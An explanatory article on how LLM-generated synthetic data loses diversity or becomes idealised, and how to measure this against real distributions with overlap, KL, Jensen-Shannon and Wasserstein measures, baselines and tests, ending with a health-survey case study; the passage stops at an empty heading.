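# Diversity and idealisation in data generated by language models, and how they are measured against real-world distributions

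## What generated data is compared with, and what can go wrong

Synthetic data is data that a computer program produces to stand in for records of real people or events. Researchers and companies now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write survey answers, patient records, activity logs, customer conversations and short biographies of invented people. Individual records often look believable, but a thousand of them can still be less varied, tidier or more cheerful than a thousand real ones.

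Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, list the main uses in social science and design research as enlarging existing datasets, prototyping, and direct analysis with the model in place of human subjects. AI developers also use generated data. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), on Nvidia's toolkit for synthetic data, cites a collection of invented Americans "aligned to real-world distributions", part of a series that Nvidia uses to train its own models. Other developers test a model by having another model play the customer.

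The harm from narrow data depends on how the data is used. A simulated survey with too little spread understates disagreement. A simulated customer who is too agreeable makes a product look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) counted 49.0% of turns as polite when GPT-4o played the customer, against 15.3% for humans, and warns that such tests can overestimate an AI agent's competence. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, worry that if a model reduces the members of a group to the group's average, employers and lenders who rely on it will tend to judge individuals by their group.

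### How a language model produces a record

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A sampling program draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the computation repeats. The number τ is the temperature. Suppose two answers have probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1. These become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. As τ approaches 0, the program always takes the most probable token. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p).

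The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of speakers. The text so far usually leaves open who is talking, so generation amounts to drawing a possible speaker and then drawing something that speaker would write. The second stage, post-training, uses example answers, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. One of its aims is a single consistent voice, which is a poor fit for a model that has to imitate a population.

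The usual remedy is a persona, a description of a person that the model must answer as: a 45-year-old woman from Ohio, say, with a college degree. But as Kang and colleagues point out, a few traits leave an individual massively underspecified. Real women who fit the description disagree with one another. The total variance of any answer Y over a set of personas c therefore has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

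The first part is the difference between the personas' average answers, and the second is the disagreement among people who share a persona. The second part was almost entirely missing when Xie and Xie had ChatGPT predict the 2004 income of 6,041 respondents in a long-running American survey from only their age, race and gender. The predictions varied far less than the real incomes, because everyone with the same three traits received essentially the same figure. Adding occupation, and then five past incomes, to the prompt restored more of the spread.

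In this example, ChatGPT was asked to predict each person's income from three traits, and a good prediction should be close to the average for people with those traits. The shrinkage becomes an error when someone treats the 6,041 predictions as if they were real people's incomes.

How the user collects the records also matters, and a claim about the data a model generates is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to return one of two answers, A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. Over 200 separate calls, it returned A every time. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single response, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Separate calls have no access to one another, but within one response each new item depends on the items already written.

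### The reference distribution

Judging whether generated data is too narrow requires a reference distribution, which is the real-world or specified distribution that the data should match. It may be a national population, one subgroup, the corpus on which the model trained, or a set of probabilities written into the prompt. The choice of reference often determines whether the data counts as too narrow.

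Whether a model's random numbers count as biased depends on what they are compared with. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compares models with the uniform distribution, on the ground that a model with no reason to favour any option should spread its probability evenly. People don't choose evenly. In the human surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 respondents who had to name a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7. A model that names 7 in 28% of calls would therefore be badly biased as a substitute for a die, but it would choose 7 about as often as those respondents did. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, which is too often for either purpose.

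*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined the characters that several models wrote into stories about 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only 5. The study compares these shares with both the US labour force and human ratings of how "male" or "female" each job seems, because a model could match people's stereotypes but not the workforce, or the reverse. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) adds a third reference, the gender shares in the fine-tuning data. If the model reproduces those accurately, the problem is in the data. The study also found that even the base model gave a higher share of women than official statistics do for nearly all of 84 occupations, so a base model is not a neutral reference either.

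Generated data can match a population overall but be wrong within subgroups. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models write thousands of personas for each of 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. A dataset with only female nurses and only male engineers could match the national share of women exactly, yet be wrong about both occupations. The gender a model favours isn't always the real majority. Women are 36% of American chemists, but three of the four models produced mostly female chemists.

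### Four errors in one set of heights

An invented example about adult heights shows each possible error separately. Suppose the men of some country average 175 cm, their heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm (a measure of the typical distance from the average), and the correlation between height and weight is 0.5. A model then generates data for 10,000 men, and each row of the table after the first contains one mistake.

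| Set of men | Average height | Standard deviation | Men above 190 cm, per 10,000 | Correlation of height and weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 175 cm | 7 cm | about 160 | 0.5 |
| Wrong average | 180 cm | 7 cm | about 770 | 0.5 |
| Too little spread | 175 cm | 3 cm | 0 | 0.5 |
| Missing tails | 175 cm | 7 cm | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relations too neat | 175 cm | 7 cm | about 160 | 0.95 |

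Heights spread evenly between 163 and 187 cm produce the row with missing tails. Their standard deviation is right, but they include no very tall or very short men. In the last row, the marginal distribution of height (the distribution of that variable taken alone) matches the reference exactly, and the one for weight can too, but the heights and weights are paired wrongly. Height accounts for a quarter of the variance in weight in the reference population but 90% in the generated set, so tall, thin men and short, heavy men are almost absent from the generated set.

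A dataset that combines the last three mistakes has an average of 175 cm, a standard deviation of 3 cm, nobody outside the range from 165 to 185 cm, and a correlation of 0.95. Anyone who checks only the average will approve it, although it leaves out about 15% of real men and makes the rest far too regular. Even the flawless dataset in the first row is too tall on average and varies too little if the reference is all adults instead of men. If women average 162 cm with a standard deviation of 6.5 cm and make up half the population, all adults together average 168.5 cm with a standard deviation of about 9.4 cm.

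*Mode collapse* means that the output is concentrated on fewer alternatives than the reference distribution, or is less spread out. *Over-dispersion* means that the output is too spread out. For example, a standard deviation of 12 cm in men's heights would put over a thousand men in every 10,000 above 190 cm. *Idealisation* means that generated data is more typical, regular, favourable or strongly correlated than real data. It can shift the average as well as reduce the spread.

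Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, compared simulated users with logs from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The simulated users acted too often, differed too little from one another and were unrealistically polite. The researchers describe this idealisation as a drift towards a "positive average person", and note that it suppresses the negative signals a company needs to predict which customers will leave.

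Generated data can also vary more than human data, though this over-dispersion gets less attention than mode collapse. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two outputs for the same prompt match, or how similar they are, and divided the result by the same measure for two human responses. On survey questions, three of four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which is mode collapse. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. This is evidence against Xie and Xie's view that reduced variance is an inevitable result of how generative models work, so whether a model's output is too narrow has to be measured case by case.

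### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The term "mode collapse" is older than chatbots. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a way of training image generators (GANs) in which two neural networks compete. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. The paper mentions a failure called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. By the time of the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), this was usually called mode collapse. According to the tutorial, complete collapse was rare, but generators often collapsed partially, producing many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

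A mode is a peak in a distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the term "mode collapse" to generators that cover only some of the peaks in their data. This happens partly because the generator and discriminator are trained against each other. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every input into the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another peak, and the cycle may repeat without the generator ever covering all the data.

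*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, extended the term to language models. It described text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, which gave almost the same answer each time it was asked the same odd question. When asked for a random integer up to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the base model chose fairly evenly. The post at first wrongly attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Conjecture added a correction. The model had learned from highly rated sample answers by ordinary supervised training. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more of the effect in text-davinci-002 than in a model that had undergone RLHF.

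The borrowed term therefore describes a similar symptom but a different mechanism, since text-davinci-002 was not trained to fool a discriminator. GAN researchers compared outputs with the training images, whereas the reply to Conjecture compared a tuned model with its base model and defined mode collapse as higher confidence and lower entropy (less unpredictability). Later usage is even looser. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied the term to 4,374 stories in which successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different authors, and the web page *Generative AI mode collapse* extends it to nearly any loss of variety after post-training, including a recognisable house style. Comparing a model only with its base model can mislead, because if the base model was over-dispersed, losing some entropy is an improvement. This is a good reason to define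 mode collapse against a reference distribution, as Skobelev and colleagues do.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse can appear in the output of a single model. It is easy to confuse with *model collapse*, which requires a chain of models in which each new model trains on data generated by the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early stage, in which models lose the tails of the original distribution, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

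When a model is trained on another model's output, rare cases can disappear through chance alone. Suppose a type of patient makes up 1 in 1,000 of the real population, and a model has learned this share exactly. If it generates 1,000 records, the chance that none of them describes such a patient is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that learns only from those records and copies their frequencies exactly will give such patients a probability of zero, and no later generation trained the same way can bring them back. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for bell curves. If each generation estimates an average and a variance from a fixed number of its predecessor's samples, the variance shrinks to zero in the long run, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

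In the experiment with a small language model, later generations narrowed towards text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also produced some text that the original model would never have produced.

Mode collapse and model collapse can make each other worse. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses an image generator that shows mode collapse in its first generation, and finds that the collapse gets worse as successors train on its output. It therefore matters whether generated data is later used for training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) separates the use of generated text for training from the use of a model to simulate survey respondents. A simulated survey can suffer from mode collapse, but it cannot cause model collapse if no model is trained on it.

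Researchers disagree about how alarming model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including a catastrophic rise in error, any rise at all, vanishing variance, lost tails, and the loss or blurring of whole modes, which some of the literature also calls mode collapse. They argue that the bleakest forecasts assume developers delete all earlier data after each round, which developers don't do. Consistent with this, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation in their experiments when they kept a random 10% of the original data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) also cites several studies in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. Rare cases are less secure, and even Schaeffer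 and colleagues consider the threat to the tails real.

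## Measuring how far apart two distributions are

After choosing a reference distribution, a researcher needs a number for how far the generated data is from it. The researcher usually divides the variable's range into bins (intervals or categories), counts the records from each dataset in each bin, divides each count by that dataset's total so that the shares add up to 1, and compares the two lists of shares. Dividing by the total makes it possible to compare 500 real records with 10,000 generated ones.

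Survey answers come with their bins already made. Suppose people rate a product from 1 to 5, and a model generates ratings of the same product:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real share (p) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generated share (q) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Midpoint of the two (m) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

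The real and generated ratings both average exactly 3. The generated ratings show mode collapse, since 80% of them are 3s and none is a 1 or a 5. How large the difference between the two distributions looks depends on the measure.

### Overlap and total variation

The overlap coefficient adds up the smaller share in each bin:

overlap = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6

It runs from 0, when the two distributions have no bin in common, to 1, when they are identical. Total variation distance adds up the gaps instead, and halves the sum:

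TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4

Overlap and total variation (TV) always add up to 1, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same result twice. TV is the share of generated records that would have to change bins to match the real shares. It also determines how well an observer could tell generated records from real ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the observer sees a real rating or a generated one. The best strategy is to guess "generated" for a 3 and "real" for anything else, which is right 70% of the time. In general, the best possible success rate is (1 + TV)/2.

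For continuous variables, the overlap is the area that two density curves share. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, compare a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a uniform distribution from 0 to 20, both with an average of 10. From 30 draws of each, they estimate an overlap of 0.46 (the exact value is about 0.43). A t-test correctly finds no difference, because it compares only the averages.

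### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A bin with pᵢ = 0 contributes nothing. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) interprets KL as the rate at which evidence builds up against q when the data comes from p. The paper applies such measures to transcripts of London criminal trials, comparing the vocabulary of trials that ended in guilty verdicts with that of the rest. If a word could occur only in trials of one kind, hearing it once would show which kind of trial it was, and KL would be infinite.

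The same thing happens with the ratings. A single rating of 1 proves that the rating is real, because the model never gives one, so KL from real to generated is infinite. In the other direction it is finite:

KL(q‖p) = 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4) = −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 bits

An infinite KL score is fair if the model cannot produce a 1. But a bin can also be empty by chance, like the missing type of patient in the earlier example of model collapse, and KL will then be infinite even though nothing is wrong with the model.

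Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint m, which is above zero wherever either of them is:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the ratings, KL(p‖m) is 0.132 bits and KL(q‖m) is 0.215 bits, so JS is about 0.174 bits. JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. As DeDeo and colleagues explain, an observer who considers a record equally likely to be real or generated lacks 1 bit of information about which it is, and JS is how much of that bit a single record supplies on average.

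JS increases only slightly when the generated data omits a rare category. If the category has a small share s in the real data, leaving it out adds only about s/2 bits. A model that omits a group making up 1% of patients, but is otherwise perfect, has a JS of 0.005 bits.

This makes small values hard to interpret. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers saw 12 promotions for instant noodles. Four of the ten models they tested chose to buy under every promotion. Although these models' answers had no variation, their JS on this question was only 0.025, because about 95% of the human answers were also "buy".

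The chi-square divergence is Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, where p is the real distribution and q is the model's. It gives much more weight than JS to errors on rare options, because it divides by the real share. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it alongside JS for security surveys. Suppose 1% of people choose an option and a model chooses it 10% of the time. JS is only about 0.03 bits, but the chi-square divergence is 0.82. If 10% of people choose the option and the model chooses it 1% of the time, JS stays the same and the chi-square divergence drops to 0.09.

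### Measures that take account of order

None of these measures accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. Suppose every real person answers 1, one model always answers 2, and another always answers 5. Both models have an overlap of 0 and a JS of 1 bit, although the first is off by only 1 point and the second by 4.

Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It gives the first model a score of 1 and the second a score of 4. For a single variable, it is the area between the two cumulative distributions, as Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, define it in their audit of random number generation:

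W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) and G(x) are the shares of real and generated records at or below x. On a scale with steps of one point, the integral becomes a sum:

| At or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Generated | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so ratings have to move 0.6 points on average. A share of 0.1 must move from 3 to 1 and another 0.1 from 3 to 5, which contributes 0.4 because each moves two points. A further 0.1 must move from 3 to 2 and another 0.1 from 3 to 4, which contributes the remaining 0.2.

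Wasserstein distance doesn't need bins. For two samples of equal size, it can be calculated by sorting both, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences between them. The result is in the units of the variable, which makes it easy to understand. In the invented example of men's heights, the set with the wrong average is 5 cm from the reference, and the bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm instead of 7 is about 3.2 cm from it. Because of the units, distances for height and income aren't comparable without first rescaling the variables.

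For categories without an order, such as types of health insurance or brands of noodles, the distance between category 2 and category 5 is meaningless, so JS or overlap is the better choice. Moon and colleagues follow this division, using JS for whether people would buy and which brand they chose, and Wasserstein for the number of packs.

### How the choice of bins changes the score

Merging bins discards information, so it can never raise JS. Merging ratings 1 and 2 into "low" and ratings 4 and 5 into "high" changes the real shares to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the generated shares to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). JS falls from 0.174 to about 0.125 bits. KL from real to generated falls from infinity to 0.55 bits, because no bin is empty any more.

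A formula from DeDeo and colleagues gives the exact loss. JS with fine bins equals JS with coarse bins plus a term for each merged group, which is the group's average share multiplied by the divergence inside it. The divergence inside a group gives more weight to whichever dataset has more records there. Each outer pair has an average share of 0.2 and an internal divergence of 0.123 bits, so it contributes 0.0245 bits. Together the two pairs contribute 0.049 bits, which is the difference between JS with fine bins (0.174) and JS with coarse bins (0.125).

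The overlap stays at 0.6 after this merger because the real share was larger in both bins of each pair, so no gaps cancelled out. Merging ratings 2, 3 and 4 would raise the overlap to 0.8, because it would combine two bins that have too few generated records with one that has too many. With a single bin, any two datasets match perfectly.

For a continuous variable someone has to decide how wide the bins are. Several standard rules exist for histograms of n records:

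- Sturges's rule uses 1 + log₂ n bins.
- Scott's rule uses a width of 3.49 standard deviations divided by the cube root of n.
- The Freedman–Diaconis rule uses twice the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by the cube root of n.

For 1,000 men's heights with a standard deviation of 7 cm, Sturges' rule gives 11 bins, Scott's rule gives bins 2.4 cm wide, and the Freedman–Diaconis rule gives bins 1.9 cm wide. These rules are designed for showing one distribution well, not for comparing two. A comparison needs identical bins for both datasets, but Scott's rule would give much narrower bins for a generated set with a standard deviation of 3 cm. It therefore makes sense to fix the edges on the reference data and leave the outermost bins open-ended, so that every generated value falls in a bin.

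Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), who work on credit risk, recommend in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* that every bin have at least 5 expected records, or 10 if the distribution is skewed. For skewed variables, they advise using bins with equal numbers of records instead of bins of equal width. They also recommend reporting the result for several numbers of bins. This would be useful in studies of generated data, where a reader usually can't tell whether a low JS reflects a good model or coarse bins.

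Smoothing is another way to deal with empty bins, and its simplest version adds a small constant to every count. Suppose the generated ratings come from 100 records, with counts of 0, 10, 80, 10 and 0. KL from real to generated is 0.67 bits after adding 1 to each count, but 1.99 bits after adding 0.01. The result depends mostly on the constant, and there is no good reason to choose one constant over another. JS is less sensitive, at 0.128 bits after adding 1 and 0.172 bits after adding 0.01. Adding 1 still lowers it noticeably, because smoothing moves the generated shares towards an even spread, which hides some of the collapse.

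Kernel smoothing replaces each record with a small bump and adds the bumps into a curve. Calignano and colleagues use it to estimate how much two distributions overlap, and warn that the estimate depends on the width of the bumps, especially for variables with hard limits. A wide bump can also hide a spike, such as when a model gives the age 35 over and over.

### How much difference chance produces

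Two samples from the same population usually differ in their shares by chance. JS can't be negative, so these differences don't cancel out, and the average JS between two such samples is above zero. This average is the noise floor, and it has a simple formula for large enough samples.

Take two samples of n records each from one population with true shares p₁ to pₖ over k bins, and call the observed shares aᵢ and bᵢ. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that when the two lists are close,

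JS ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (8pᵢ) nats

(A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) Each observed share has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so the squared gap between two independent ones averages 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Substituting this, and using the fact that the shares sum to 1, gives

expected JS ≈ Σᵢ 2(1 − pᵢ) / (8n) = (k − 1) / (4n) nats

With 20 bins and 100 records a side, this is 19/400 = 0.0475 nats, or about 0.07 bits, even when the two distributions are identical. With 1,000 records a side it is 0.007 bits. In the ratings example, 100 records a side would give a floor of 0.014 bits, well below the observed 0.174. Sampling noise also lowers overlap, so if the 20 bins are equally likely, two samples of 100 records from the same population overlap by only about 0.75.

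Karasan and Hekimoğlu also ran 10,000 simulations, reportedly with 10 bins and 500 records per sample. Their average JS divergence of 0.0023 nats is half of what the formula gives for those settings. It would fit 1,000 records per sample, or one sample of 500 compared with the exact distribution. The derivation doesn't depend on the simulation, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to copy their benchmark values.

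Their rule of 5 records per bin keeps the approximation valid, but it doesn't protect against noise either. A researcher who uses as many bins as the rule allows, n/5, has a floor of about 0.07 bits however large the sample is. Using far fewer bins provides most of the protection.

The formula also explains why studies usually compare one variable at a time. Five variables with five categories each have 3,125 possible combinations. With 3,000 records in each dataset, the formula gives a floor of 0.38 bits, but it is no longer reliable when there is only about one record per combination. When variables are compared separately, however, JS can be 0 for each of them even though the relations between them are wrong, as in the earlier set of heights and weights that were too strongly correlated.

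### Baselines and intervals

Comparing real data with real data gives a more informative baseline than a formula does. The method is to split the real records at random into two halves, compute the distance between the halves, and repeat this a thousand times. These distances show how far apart two sets of real records usually are, in the same units and with the same bins as the comparison between real and generated data.

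Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, compared 124 real counselling email conversations, which they couldn't publish, with 86 that counsellors and role-players had written as a substitute. No language model wrote any of the text, but the method applies directly to generated data. The JS between the two sets for counsellors' strategies was 0.0035. Random halves of the real data differed by 0.0016 on average, and 96% of the splits differed by less than 0.0035. For scale, two unrelated English counselling datasets were 0.27 and 0.31 away. The substitute was therefore close to the real emails but detectably different.

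*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) uses the same kind of baseline for generated survey answers. Cummins had nine models imitate 85 real participants, under 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt. On a scale measuring belief in a just world, with answers rescaled to a range of 1, random halves of the human sample had a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, and 95% of splits fell between 0.02 and 0.09. The generated samples were on average 0.19 from the human data, and the central 95% ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. Compared with this baseline, most generated samples were clearly further from the human data than a second human sample would be, but some were within the human range.

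Splitting n real records in half leaves n/2 on each side, so by the formula above, the noise between the halves is about twice the noise between two full samples of n. A generated dataset can therefore look as good as real data partly because the halves are small. Using the same sample size in both comparisons removes this advantage.

Simple predictors can also serve as baselines. Moon and colleagues pooled the human answers from all 12 promotions and used this one distribution as the prediction for each promotion. For the number of packs, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.641, compared with 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled distribution was therefore closer to the human answers than any model was, including models that adjusted their answers to each promotion. A second baseline, which put every shopper at the human average for the promotion,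 had a distance of 2.665, and eight of the ten models fell between the two baselines.

A distance computed from finite samples also needs an uncertainty interval, which the bootstrap can provide. This method resamples the real and generated records separately, with replacement, keeping each sample at its original size, and recomputes the distance. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original distance is. DeDeo and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for KL, because some of the new samples will have an empty bin, which makes the divergence infinite.

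With JS, the bootstrap can also correct for the noise floor. The observed value already contains some noise, and resampling adds a second round of it, so the resampled values are too high on average by roughly the same amount as the original. DeDeo and colleagues subtract this excess:

corrected JS = 2 × observed JS − average resampled JS

If the observed value is 0.10 bits and the resampled values average 0.13, the corrected value is 0.07.

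The interval covers only the variation that the researcher resamples. Moon and colleagues resampled the 12 promotions, so their intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of promotions, but capture little of the variation from the choice of the 52 respondents. If each person contributes several records, resampling single records makes the interval too narrow, so it is better to resample people and keep each person's records together.

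### Significance tests

Significance tests address a different question. They ask whether the differences are larger than chance would produce if both datasets came from the same distribution. The chi-square test multiplies the chi-square divergence by the number of generated records, treating the reference shares as known:

χ² = n Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

For five bins, the conventional 5% threshold is 9.49. Suppose a model's ratings have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.41, 0.2 and 0.09. They overlap with the real shares by 0.99, which is good enough for nearly any purpose, and the divergence is 0.00125. With 1,000 records, χ² is 1.25 and the model passes. With 10,000 records it is 12.5 and the model fails, although its output hasn't changed. Conversely, ten ratings with the collapsed shares of the original example give χ² = 7, which is a pass. (Ten records are too few for the test to be reliable, but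 that is rather the point.)

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, for continuous variables, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0.2 in the table of cumulative shares above. For two samples of n records each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 records per sample and 0.006 for 100,000, so a gap of one percentage point is significant in a large enough dataset. Zhao and colleagues chose a stricter 1% level for this reason, but that only raises the sample size at which a small difference becomes significant. In the chi-square example, it raises the number of records at which the model fails from about 7,600 to about 10,600.

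Permutation tests work with any distance. A permutation test pools the two datasets, repeatedly reshuffles the labels "real" and "generated" at random, recomputes the distance each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. Calignano and colleagues recommend permutation tests for overlap, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend them for sparse bins. They avoid the approximations of the chi-square test, but they too will find even a trivial difference significant if the samples are large.

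Nobody expects a language model to match a population exactly, so rejecting the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal mostly confirms that the sample was big enough to detect a difference. The size of the distance, reported with a baseline and an uncertainty interval, is more useful. Tests help more with small samples, where they can stop someone from mistaking noise for a real difference.

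### Square roots and natural logarithms

Papers and software don't all mean the same thing by "Jensen-Shannon". The function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the divergence, usually called the Jensen-Shannon distance. (The square root has the mathematical advantage that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.) Its default logarithm is the one in SciPy's entropy function, which is natural. RDocumentation's *JSD* page describes a function for the language R that uses base 2 by default, and a user on GitHub reports a package that calls its output a distance but returns the divergence. The same five-point example therefore has four possible scores:

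| | Base-2 logarithms | Natural logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | 0.174 | 0.120 |
| Square root | 0.417 | 0.347 |
| Maximum of the divergence | 1 | 0.693 |
| Maximum of the square root | 1 | 0.833 |

Taking the square root of a divergence to get a distance makes small values look much larger. For example, a divergence of 0.01 bits becomes a distance of 0.1. Scores from two papers can't be meaningfully compared without knowing whether each paper reports the divergence or the distance.

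### Generated health records compared with a US survey

Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, used JS to compare generated records with the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a large US health survey. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for records representing the adults of Colorado and Mississippi in 2023. The prompt listed 14 survey questions and the permitted answers, but no example records or target percentages. The models wrote 75 records per call until each dataset was as large as the real sample, which had 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi.

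The researchers then computed JS in bits between the generated and real answers to each question. These are the results for half of the questions, with the average of all 14:

| Variable | Colorado, Gemini | Colorado, GPT | Mississippi, Gemini | Mississippi, GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| General health | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
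| Smoking | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.093 |
| Income | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.102 |
| Diabetes | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Health insurance | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.178 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.046 |

Chance explains little of this. Even for a question with ten categories, the formula gives a noise floor of about 0.0005 bits for Colorado and 0.001 for Mississippi. Because the real survey is weighted and the 75 records in one response aren't independent, the true floor is probably somewhat higher, but hardly high enough to account for 0.1 bits.

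Both models reproduced the main contrast between the states, with Coloradans healthier and richer, but the reassuring averages combine easy questions with hard ones. The models had little trouble with sex, which has two categories of nearly equal size, and the most trouble with questions that had many categories or rare ones. They did far worse on insurance than on any other question. Gemini gave too many people a plan from their employer, GPT put too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and both produced too few uninsured people. GPT produced none at all, which is not an accident of sampling. Because that bin is empty, KL from real to generated would be infinite.

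Anderson and colleagues used the records to build a synthetic population in which every small neighbourhood has the right mix of residents. Their method, iterative proportional fitting, changes how often each record is used until the totals for age, sex, race, income and education match the census. In Colorado, this turned 6,220 records into 4.4 million synthetic adults. The fitting reduced the average JS for Mississippi from 0.046 to 0.021 with GPT and from 0.031 to 0.021 with Gemini, but barely changed the Colorado averages. Populations made from the real survey records had an average of 0.007, although the comparison favours them because the researchers measured them against the survey they came from.

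Reweighting can't add uninsured people to data that has no records of them. It also moved some variables further from the real distribution. For example, the JS for body mass index in GPT's Mississippi data rose from 0.008 to 0.048.

A low JS for a whole state also doesn't guarantee that each neighbourhood has the right mix of people. Across neighbourhoods, the share of residents in fair or poor health in GPT's Colorado population had a correlation of 0.77 with published estimates, not far below the 0.83 for real survey records. The real records had an advantage here because the health estimates derive from the 2023 BRFSS. For insurance coverage, where the estimates come from a different survey, the correlation was −0.08, against 0.59 for the real records, so the synthetic population had no useful information about where insured people live.

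### What a symmetric distance leaves out

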